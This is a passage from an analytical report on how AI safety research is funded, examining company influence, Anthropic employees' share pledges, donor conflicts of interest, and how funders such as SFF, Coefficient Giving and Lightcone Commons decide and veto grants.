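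The OpenAI Foundation is much richer and harder to assess. Its AI resilience programme covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme. By late September it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion in a year is measured in approved agreements, not payments. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience team. Researchers have no way to apply for its grants. Until the foundation publishes a list of its grants, outsiders can't tell whether it is willing to fund work that might embarrass OpenAI.

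### The argument for other money

The argument for outside funding is that whoever pays for research influences which questions researchers ask and which answers reach the public. AI companies stand to gain or lose from some of those answers, so funders without that stake need to pay for some of the research.

This modest conclusion doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest, and it leaves open how much research needs outside money. A company-funded study may be much better than no study. But each step of the argument needs evidence, and most of the available evidence comes from other industries.

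### Does the funder change the research?

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can affect research without anyone committing fraud. The company can withhold inconvenient internal findings, publish favourable ones, or restrict the data that outsiders need. The article is a perspective piece arguing for a position, and most of its cases involve social media.

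One of those cases concerns statistical standards. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10% of the time. Meta and academics used a stricter standard when they studied possible harms around the 2020 US election. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers didn't count the effect as significant, although it would have met the standard used for benefits.

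Grants can have an effect even if the company never touches the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection": a company funds the researchers whose honest views already suit it, and those researchers publish more and rise faster. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, and half of them use methods that tend to make AI models look safe. If company grants let 30 of that half write a second paper, 80 of the year's 130 papers will be reassuring. That is 62% instead of 50%, and nobody has changed their mind. (A donor who funds only worried researchers would cause the opposite distortion.)

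The strongest findings Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite come from medicine, tobacco and soft drinks. Studies funded by drug and device makers routinely report better results. Tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and reviewers funded by soda companies more often found no clear link between sugar and obesity.

These findings make influence on AI safety research likely, but they don't show how large it is. The analogy with tobacco is also imperfect, because tobacco companies wanted people to believe their product was harmless, whereas AI developers sometimes publicise dangers themselves. In spring 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Such an announcement both warns of a danger and advertises the model's abilities.

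### Company money in AI research

The best numbers on company funding of AI research in general come from Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences up to 2022. Despite the title, they counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit. By their count, companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The true shares are probably higher because authors sometimes leave funders out.

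| Who funded the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | References to ten leading fields | Average age of work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 77% | 4.79 years |
| A public or nonprofit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 75% | 4.92 years |
| Nobody acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 72% | 5.03 years |

Company-funded papers get about twice as many citations as papers with public or nonprofit funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers have high impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of nonprofit-funded ones, but these percentages exaggerate the gap, and median citation counts are a safer comparison. The percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so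 dividing by that number gives smaller groups higher percentages. If the index grew with the square root of the number of papers, a group five times as large would score less than half as high even if its papers were equally well cited.

The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weaker. Company-funded papers cite each other about 2 percentage points more than other papers cite them, but the same gap is even larger for publicly funded and unfunded papers. The differences in subject range and in the age of cited work are also small. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say it explains 13.3% of the variance, but the variance explained is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

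None of this measures whether company money changes a paper's conclusions. Companies may simply choose strong researchers, or fund tools that everyone has to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch software. The data also stop in 2022 and cover all of AI, with no separate results for safety. A more relevant earlier study, which Gnewuch and Ruas cite, found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. A tie doesn't prove bias, but the figure suggests that outside critics of the industry are often not very independent of it.

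Direct evidence of how company money affects safety research is scarce, and the clearest example is about limits on what researchers can say. FAR.AI tests AI models for clients before release, and its *We are committed to transparency* explains that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting publicly on the results. FAR.AI says it will never sign anything that would limit its freedom to comment on models already available to the public. That policy is sensible, but the public may most need a warning before a dangerous model is released. These agreements are also part of contracts for services, and a company grant with no confidentiality terms wouldn't restrict FAR.AI in the same way.

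Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract published work on the problems of large language models. This is a single example, and a company has far more power over an employee than over a grantee.

Disclosure is also a problem. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its awards or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Some recipients may have published nothing relevant, but many would normally have produced several papers each, so many acknowledgements are probably missing.

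### Where companies' interests differ from the public's

AI companies want a lot of safety research to succeed. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, so its developer benefits from research on making it reliable. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Transformer, which reports the remark, notes that critics see this as motivated reasoning. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.)

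Some AI policy proposals would slow companies down a great deal. Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, off-switches, liability laws and certification of data centres. Few developers would pay a think tank to argue for all of these.

This difference affects q, the probability that someone else would pay for a piece of work. q may be high for reliability research that a company can use, because the company has its own reason to fund it. The company is unlikely to pay for a study that might justify delaying its next model, so q then depends on other funders. A small funder that wants to counter company influence will therefore usually do more good by funding such a study than by replacing company money in reliability research.

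A company may badly want to test its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, but prefer to keep the results private. The company can pay for such a test itself, but an outside funder may need to pay for one whose results are published.

### What companies can offer

AI companies have things that philanthropists mostly can't buy, most importantly access. Even a well-funded researcher can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. Developers also have to adopt a safety technique before it can make their models safer. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to separate industry and universities completely, because collaborations can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and help good ideas reach real products.

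Computing time is another advantage. NVIDIA values its commitment at about $50 million a year, equal to most of what SFF expects to give away in 2026. If that figure reflects market prices, the commitment will cost NVIDIA less. Recipients can't use computing time to pay salaries, but it could make possible experiments that small funders couldn't afford.

Company-linked funders can also attract experienced staff. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt's website still listed no successor. The move may help the OpenAI Foundation make better grants, but grantmakers are scarce, and a funder outside the AI companies has lost one of its few specialists.

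Pooled funding can keep the benefits of company money while reducing each company's control. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with money from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI's share is only about a fifth, so the programme could probably survive without it. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, a British government agency and others jointly funded a call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. A researcher with one of these grants has less reason to please a particular company than someone funded by that company alone.

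### What Anthropic's staff have promised

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 made its staff and founders potentially much larger donors than everyone else in the field. Employees have promised shares to charities of their choice. Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees, and one for each given by newer employees. According to its prospectus, it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. At the share prices TechCrunch used, the employees' pledges are worth about $23 billion and the match about $53 billion, which implies that roughly two thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-for-one match.

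Anthropic's separate Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the company's shares. Its stake can grow by 2 percentage points each time the company's valuation passes a new threshold, starting at 50% above the offer price. The fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, so the fund may not become an important source of money for preventing catastrophes.

A small part of the employees' money would be enough to change the field. A twentieth of the $76 billion in pledges and matches, spread over ten years, would give AI safety $380 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave it in 2025.

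These sums could shrink because the co-founders' pledges aren't legally binding. UA.News notes that the total from staff depends on whether employees keep their promises and on the share price when they do. The company's commitment is firmer, because it has told investors about its obligations and set shares aside. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the giving comes at a cost to shareholders. The match also gives employees a strong reason to follow through, because charities lose $4 for every $1 that someone on the higher rate keeps back.

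The money will arrive in stages. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. Most will then have to schedule sales in advance, many with a 60-day wait. Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering* gives the basic lock-up as 180 days for directors, officers and most other holders, and 365 days for the co-founders and certain stockholders.

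That puts the general release in mid-May 2027 at the latest and the founders' release in November 2027. Some holders can sell much sooner. The schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* allows sales of up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days. However, it was drawn up before Anthropic enlarged the offering, and it covers some outside shareholders as well as staff.

TNW warns that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations". If those valuations collapsed, groups that had used donated shares to expand would have to shrink quickly. A collapse might also slow AI development and make some of their work less urgent, but the need for that work probably wouldn't fall at the same rate as the funding. Money from Skype or Facebook fortunes reduces this risk somewhat, though technology shares often fall together.

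### When an employee gives

Suppose an Anthropic engineer with $10 million in shares gives $1 million worth to a group campaigning for a law that would reduce the company's value by 5%. If the gift raises the law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point, the engineer's expected loss on the other $9 million is $4,500, which is too small to affect most people's decisions.

The same calculation gives a very different result for a co-founder. The pledges imply that the seven co-founders hold about $20 billion each on average, of which they would keep $4 billion. A $1 million gift to the same campaign would cost a co-founder about $10 million in expectation. The charities due to receive the pledged shares would bear about $8 million of that loss. Anthropic's shareholders as a whole would lose about $750 million in expectation.

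An ordinary employee's gift is financially much closer to independent money than a founder's gift or a company grant. Promising to give shares away doesn't remove a founder's conflict of interest, because a donor who cares about malaria or animal welfare still wants those shares to be worth a lot. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share with no economic value gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The co-founders could give away all their ordinary shares and keep those votes, although a separate trust elects most of the board.

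For most employees, beliefs are a bigger problem than financial interest. People who work at Anthropic presumably tend to think that building advanced AI there is defensible, so they may be less likely to support groups that want to stop it. Transformer quotes a forum commenter who predicted that donors from the industry will be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them". That is a guess, and the employees who give most may be those with the most doubts. But a funder whose staff and donors mostly share one view of AI companies will overlook some good projects, even if nobody is trying to protect the value of their shares.

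When Anthropic matches an employee's gift at the higher rate, three of every four dollars reaching the charity come from the company, although the employee picks the charity. That choice limits the company's influence over where the money goes, but it may not reassure a legislator who learns that a supposedly independent group got most of a large gift from Anthropic. The matching shares are also Class N stock, which has almost no voting rights but the same economic rights as ordinary shares, so a charity that keeps them has a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

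Groups that might review Anthropic's safety claims have the hardest decision about whether to accept money from its staff. The company's safety policy, updated in February 2026, recommends that major developers commission reviews from independent bodies, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the update, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. A reviewer that sold donated shares immediately would own no stake in the company but could still depend on its staff for funding. This is one of the best uses for outside money, and a few million dollars a year could be enough to let a small testing group turn such gifts down.

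### Investors who fund safety work

Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the largest donors outside the AI companies, have invested in them. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz also invested in that round, and that his and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes both men as funders of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

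Neither investment makes the donor's whole fortune lab-affiliated. In mid-November 2025, Forbes India put the Anthropic stake at an estimated $500 million, against roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal wealth and Good Ventures. A law that cut Anthropic's value by 20% would have cost the couple about $100 million, or 0.5% of their wealth. Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since February 2026, so the stake is probably worth more than $1 billion now if nobody has sold it.

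Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can no longer profit from the stake personally, but their philanthropy still benefits when Anthropic does well if the vehicle will later fund grants they care about. KSL reports that they haven't disclosed which nonprofit holds the stake, so outsiders can't check how separate it is from Coefficient's budget.

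Tallinn's record is some evidence that investors can fund work against their financial interests. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting frontier AI companies to inspect one another for security risks. His list of priorities also includes speed limits and liability laws, which could cost him a lot if he still holds Anthropic shares. He might have been even more willing to fund such work without the shares, but a donor trying to protect an investment would hardly choose those priorities.

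### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient adopted a stricter rule for newer investments. When it invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, the shares go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bednets, and not to Coefficient or Good Ventures. The rule is meant to ensure that Coefficient has no financial stake in companies its AI policy grants might affect. AMF says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although their value is uncertain.

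How well the rule works depends on how much Coefficient would cut its own grants to AMF, which are already large. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $212 million grant for AMF's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded by Good Ventures. Suppose Coefficient had planned to give another $200 million, and AMF then sold its AI shares for $150 million. If Coefficient cut its next grant to $50 million, it would have an extra $150 million for other causes, just as if it had kept the shares and sold them itself. If it still gave the full $200 million, AMF would have the extra $150 million.

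A public promise not to reduce AMF's grants in this way would make the rule much stronger. Even without one, the rule probably helps. AMF decides when to sell, and the staff who make AI policy grants have little reason to favour a start-up because its shares might pay for bednets. The bigger limitation is that the rule covers investments made by Coefficient and Good Ventures but doesn't seem to cover the older Anthropic stake, which belongs to the undisclosed nonprofit.

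### Donor-advised funds and refusing the money

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when paying in, and later recommends which organisations should receive the money. Anthropic works with providers of such funds, including Daffy, and UA.News expects some of the donated shares to go into them.

Passing company money through one of these funds changes who legally owns it but usually not who chooses the grants. An employee who puts shares into an account and then recommends a grant still has the same job, friends and opinions. If the fund sells the shares first, the grantee gets cash whose value no longer depends on Anthropic. But these funds can make anonymous grants, so a grantee trying to avoid lab-affiliated money may receive some without knowing it. They also tend to avoid 501(c)(4) groups, so much of Anthropic's matched giving may never reach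 the lobbying organisations with the fewest other donors.

Astralis avoids most of these judgements by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also refuses money from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This policy suits Astralis's work, which includes AI governance in Europe and cooperation with China, where officials might distrust a group that takes money from American companies. Astralis is also considering grants for oversight of AI companies.

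Astralis's rule on who can donate is easy to explain, but it doesn't follow donors' financial interests very closely. A junior Anthropic engineer who wants to fund a campaign against the company can't give to Astralis. An outside investor with a billion dollars in Anthropic shares might be able to, because Manifund's summary of the rule doesn't mention investors, though Astralis's gift acceptance policy may cover them. A rule based on how much of a donor's wealth is in AI shares would follow those interests better, but Astralis would have to inspect donors' finances, and outsiders would find the rule harder to check.

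Refusing company money has been affordable so far, since Astralis still expected to raise more in 2026 than SFF would give. Refusing will mean giving up more funding if Anthropic's employees start giving on the scale they have promised, because other funders will then be able to make much larger grants. For a group doing ordinary technical research, a small gain in credibility might not be worth losing that much funding. Someone investigating whether Anthropic's models are safe to release could lose much more credibility by taking the money.

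## Independent judgement and the effect of having many funders

A small funder that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on Coefficient Giving. It may be spending Good Ventures' money, or it may be making the grants that Coefficient's staff recommend, and it can do one without the other. A donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations contributes new money but relies on the judgement of Coefficient's staff. BlueDot Impact chooses its own grantees but funds them partly with Coefficient's money.

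Having several funders with their own money keeps projects going if the largest donor leaves. It also gives a project that Coefficient has misjudged a second chance, provided the funders make their own decisions. Where their money comes from affects those decisions, because a fund that will have to ask Coefficient for its next budget has a reason not to stray too far from Coefficient's views.

### The 2023 separation

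Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. It also paid the whole operations budget of EA Funds, around $700,000 a year.

The two organisations also shared people. Asya Bergal chaired the fund as a volunteer while working for Open Philanthropy. Bergal's supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran it. But Bergal and colleagues list three other permanent fund managers, who worked elsewhere, and Bergal warned applicants in write-ups not to treat the fund's decisions as a guide to Open Philanthropy's. The fund probably chose individual grants fairly independently, but its budget and leadership were much less separate from Open Philanthropy.

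After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted EA Funds to be visibly independent, and Open Philanthropy's staff suggested how to do it. In August 2023 they announced that Bergal would step down, as would the chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again, though an ordinary fund manager could still work there. Parikh would meet a different board member. They hoped that people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that the funds could support work Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Parikh expected to decide some grants differently from Open Philanthropy, but didn't plan to oppose its views for the sake of it.

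Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with the 2-to-1 match, which lasted six months and was capped at $3.5 million per fund. It wouldn't match donations from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or who seemed to give over $20 million a year to the wider field, because it didn't want the funds to rely on another major donor.

Two thirds of the matched money therefore came from Open Philanthropy, a higher share than the 45% that the separation was meant to reduce. But other donors now decided how much of Open Philanthropy's money the fund would get. Zabel wrote that the match was meant to amplify the choices of outsiders who had evaluated the funds for themselves. Without the match, the money would probably have gone to other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio. So until the cap was reached, a donor who preferred the Long-Term Future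 Fund to those grants could redirect two of Open Philanthropy's dollars with one of their own.

EA Funds estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund could usefully spend another $1 million a month. It expected the public to give about $120,000 a month, which the match would turn into $360,000. Donors instead gave more than $400,000 a month of their own money, and by 21 December their $1.75 million had used up the fund's entire match. The Infrastructure Fund had reached only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million.

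Because of the separation, EA Funds had to replace two chairs when good fund managers were hard to hire. It also gave up a predictable grant and had to raise money instead.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund with two funders

When applications opened for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named Jaan Tallinn as the round's only funder. Dustin Moskovitz joined later and is paying for 46% of the main round, almost exactly the share of the Long-Term Future Fund's funding that came from Open Philanthropy in 2022. According to Manifund, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million, close to the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in all of 2025, so Moskovitz's money seems to have added to Tallinn's rather than replaced it.

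Tallinn is the sole funder of 45 of the 115 grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list and shares the other 70 with Moskovitz. Their shares are often very unequal. For example, Dovetail, an agent foundations group, gets $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz.

It is harder to say who decides on the grants. Twelve part-time evaluators, called recommenders, proposed the 2026 grants, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets each funder choose how far to defer to each recommender and adjust the final amounts. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by one of the 2026 recommenders, credits SFF with keeping philanthropy responsive to its funders' views. So Moskovitz has the final say over his share, but there is no sign that Coefficient's staff took part.

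Some of the results look quite different from Coefficient's grants, though the money comes from the same fortune, because other people evaluated the applications. Lightcone Infrastructure, which lost Good Ventures' support in 2024, is getting $3.0 million of Moskovitz's money through SFF, and PauseAI Global is getting $480,000. It isn't clear how much of this was Moskovitz deferring to the recommenders and how much was a change in his own views, since Good Ventures had already relaxed some of its exclusions in 2025.

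Other grants add less, such as the $771,000 FAR.AI is getting from Moskovitz through SFF on top of the $35 million in grants that Coefficient recommended in 2025. In the critique, the recommender complains that SFF's evaluators pay too little attention to displacing Good Ventures' money. The recommender also says Good Ventures is often happy for other funders to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund.

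SFF in 2026 is therefore only about half independent of the largest donor in its money, but probably more independent than that in its decisions. (Adding Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor, did nothing for its independence from AI companies. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.)

### What five funders catch and what they let through

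Suppose a good project has an even chance of convincing any one funder. With one funder, it gets money half the time. With five who judge independently, it goes unfunded only if all five reject it, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At least one backs it about 97% of the time, even though no funder has become a better judge.

More funders also make it more likely that someone will pay for a harmful project. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of its value, the person who most overestimates it is the most likely to act. This can happen even if nobody in the group is reckless or selfish. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads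 through the air. Most think it is too dangerous to publish, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

If five funders assess a harmful project independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Each additional funder makes the trade-off worse. A second funder raises a good project's chance of being funded by 25 percentage points and a harmful one's by 9. A fifth adds only 3 points for the good project and nearly 7 for the harmful one.

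Going from one funder to five raises a good project's chance of being funded by 47 percentage points and a harmful project's by 31. If the two kinds of project are equally common, the extra funders help overall as long as a harmful project does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a good project does good. If there are nine good projects for every harmful one, that limit rises to about 14 times.

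Most bad grants in this field only waste money. The unilateralist's curse matters mainly for the few that can do wider damage, such as those for clumsy lobbying or for biological research that someone could misuse.

### The price of caution

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss several remedies. People can share their reasons before acting, allow for the chance that they themselves are too optimistic, or defer to a group decision such as a vote. The figures for the second and third remedies use the same assumptions as before.

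| Who can approve a grant | Chance a good project is funded | Chance a harmful project is funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 97% | 41% |
| Any one of five, with a stricter standard | 72% | 10% |
| Two of five must agree | 81% | 8% |
| Three of five must agree | 50% | 1% |

The figures for the stricter standard assume that funders' errors follow a bell curve. To bring the overall risk back to 10%, each funder has to cut its own chance of accepting a harmful project from 10% to about 2%. Each then accepts only about 23% of good projects, but with five funders, most good projects still get funded. Funders can apply this standard without meeting, but each needs to know how many others could have made the same grant, and most can only guess.

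Requiring two approvals does better on both counts, but all five funders have to examine every project, and evaluators are already scarce. The requirement also rules out projects that only one funder appreciates, and finding those is much of the reason for having five funders. With a majority vote, a good project's chances are no better than with a single funder.

Discussion between funders takes relatively little effort, and it helps most when one funder knows something the others don't. SFF's recommenders can read one another's notes. *SFF is very suboptimal* gives a first-hand account of a recommender noticing that a colleague's settings implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed them after hearing the objection. (A recommender who may have been that colleague replied that the original settings made more sense in context.) But funders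 can also persuade one another to make mistakes or to reject a good but unusual idea.

Applying these remedies to every grant would be a mistake. One willing funder should be enough for an ordinary project that might simply fail.

### Funders who think alike

The 97% and 41% figures hold only if funders make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all five follow the same opinion half the time and judge for themselves the other half. A good project's chance of finding money falls from 97% to 73%, and a harmful one's from 41% to 25%. A good project that one funder has rejected now has a 25% chance with the next, not 50%. Having similar funders is therefore somewhat safer, but it removes much of the benefit of having several.

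The small AI safety funds share a lot of evaluators. Of the fifteen people whom Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November 2026, at least six have also worked for another small fund. Oliver Habryka and Parikh managed the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lowe Lundin heads its successor. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Scott Alexander, who runs his own grant programme, wrote in *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate SFF's grants this year. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), also advises a larger funder, Schmidt Sciences, on its AI safety programme.

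The donors overlap at least as much. Tallinn pays for more than half of SFF's main round and offered $10 million for Lightcone Commons' first round, on condition that others matched it. He also supported the Long-Term Future Fund years earlier, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) records $675,000 from him through SFF. Moskovitz is the source of most of Coefficient's money, nearly half of SFF's round, and about $5 million of the money first offered to Lightcone Commons. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it sent most of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons' first round and the rest to its own successor.

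Funders that share people don't always hold the same opinions. A small group of evaluators can also avoid funding only their own views if they are willing to support work they disagree with. Habryka approved $220,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for another year of Alexander Turner's alignment research, although he disagreed strongly with the direction of most of it. In the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, he still counts the fund's support for Turner among its best recent grants, partly because the work had shown him that he was at least partly wrong.

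In the same report, Habryka describes approving $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical approach to alignment he had engaged with relatively little. He relied on good references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions, and wrote that he was "substantially deferring to other people". This was probably sensible for such technical work, but if several funders ask the same few experts, their decisions are closer to one opinion than to several.

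SFF tries to avoid this by changing its recommenders regularly and giving some of them different questions. In 2026 it had six recommenders on its main track and three on each of two others. Shapira describes the Freedom Track as being about avoiding concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track as being about using AI to help people with little power. SFF expected the Freedom Track to distribute $2–4 million, but it distributed $31.22 million, about half the round. Unusual perspectives can attract a lot of money, but that money depended on three recommenders and two funders.

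### A mistake that another funder partly covered

The clearest example of a blind spot comes from Coefficient Giving. In October 2025 it acknowledged that it had been slow to act on its own view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile. It said it was now "playing catch-up" and was glad that AISTOF had already made some independent grants in the area.

Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded AISTOF to fill urgent gaps. It has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. But Coefficient's giving to technical safety, security and building up the field rose by $183 million in 2025, about 12 times AISTOF's estimated giving that year. So AISTOF can't have made up for most of Coefficient's delay, though it could have kept some good teams going until more money arrived.

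The admission is fairly credible because Coefficient had little reason to invent a mistake of its own. But it appeared in an article recruiting new donors, and Coefficient didn't name any project that AISTOF had rescued. AISTOF doesn't publish a full list of its grants, and Manifund's database itemises only about 9% of the fund's estimated giving, so outsiders can't check how much of that giving went to technical research before Coefficient sped up.

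AISTOF's independence also comes mostly from who chooses its grants. In the same article, Coefficient offered to introduce its advisory clients to AISTOF and other pooled funds. Any donors who came that way may have trusted Coefficient's opinion of Zhang, but Zhang still chose the grants.

Coefficient's mistake here was mainly that it moved too slowly. It already believed that technical safety deserved more money but hadn't yet acted on that belief. A small fund can fill the gap left by such a delay if it moves sooner, even if it is no better at judging research. There is less public evidence of a small funder backing something that Coefficient had considered and rejected, and later turning out to be right.

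### Who can stop a grant

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators and funders cannot block another funder's grant. Evaluators can criticise each other's plans, and funders can read nearly all the evaluations before committing money. Habryka wants people with very different worldviews to be able to share the cost of whatever they both want to support. The platform's own nonprofit and company can decline to send a particular grant, but the funder can still pay the grantee directly. This matches the case in which any one of five funders can approve a grant, except that open argument gives some protection against bad decisions.

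SFF has more ways to reject a proposal. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs its process, considers itself responsible for the effects of the grants it handles and can refuse to handle one. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose likely benefits and harms were in dispute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, 2026). These were roughly one in six of the round's 200 or so proposals. Each organisation could support a proposal, oppose it or abstain. SFC typically told recommenders the totals but kept individual answers private.

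SFC at first told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants. It later said this was a miscommunication and the panel's opinions weren't binding. If nine organisations each wrongly object to 10% of good projects, independently of one another, and any one of them can veto, 61% of good projects get blocked. When the panel only advises, SFC can fund a project despite a lone objection.

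SFC still made the final decision about which applications to facilitate. Manifund quotes SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, as saying that the year's process caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that SFC didn't facilitate some applications that evaluators had recommended. SFF had also introduced eligibility rules meant to keep advocacy from taking a large share of the money. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that these rules wasted evaluators' time and risked missing good grants.

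The panel's members also have conflicts of interest. SFC wanted organisations active in the same areas as the disputed proposals, and people who know an area well often compete for money in it. Only four of the nine members have agreed to be named. Three of these, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received grants in the same round. The fourth is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Andrew Critch, a member of SFC's board, has a part-time post. This doesn't mean that they judged unfairly, but an applicant who suspects that a rival objected cannot check. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic.

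On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing the round's results, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. The panel seems to have had nothing to do with the withdrawal. SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The funders wouldn't pay the rest of the recommended money, though Wentworth had already received an advance through SFF's faster speculation grants.

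SFF objected to Wentworth's statements and didn't claim that the research was dangerous, so the withdrawal wasn't really a defence against the unilateralist's curse. Donors can reasonably refuse to support someone whose public statements they find offensive. But researchers who rely on SFF now have more reason to be careful about what they say, much as Good Ventures' grantees did after 2024.

Lightcone Commons' rules wouldn't let one funder stop another from supporting a researcher in that position. How much that helps depends on whether the other funders are willing to pay. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million tentatively offered for its first round. The round has since grown to an expected $45 million, and Lightcone Commons no longer publishes what most of the funders are giving. A project that neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz wants to support may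 still get funding there, but probably much less.

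## How small funders choose what to fund

Small funders differ a great deal in how many people must support a project before it gets money. A committee usually wants several members to agree, while a regrantor can decide alone. An open public round invites comments from anyone. The S-process calculates each grant from what evaluators and donors say they value. These rules affect which good projects a funder misses and how easily someone could get money for a bad one.

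### A committee of part-time specialists

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on a committee, which in July 2021 had four regular managers and one guest. That month's report by Bergal and colleagues covers 18 grants worth $982,469, an average of about $55,000. The fund had just switched from application rounds to accepting applications all year. This suited applicants who needed money soon, but managers now had to judge each proposal against a general standard instead of comparing it with others in the same round.

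Under this method, one manager usually takes charge of an application, questions the applicant and people who know the work, and proposes a decision. The other managers read the notes and give their views. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes what managers look for at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund. They ask what additional money would achieve, since a researcher who does good work with $100,000 might not be able to use millions. They will fund people with no experience in AI safety who show other signs of promise. They also accept a high risk of failure if success would be valuable enough.

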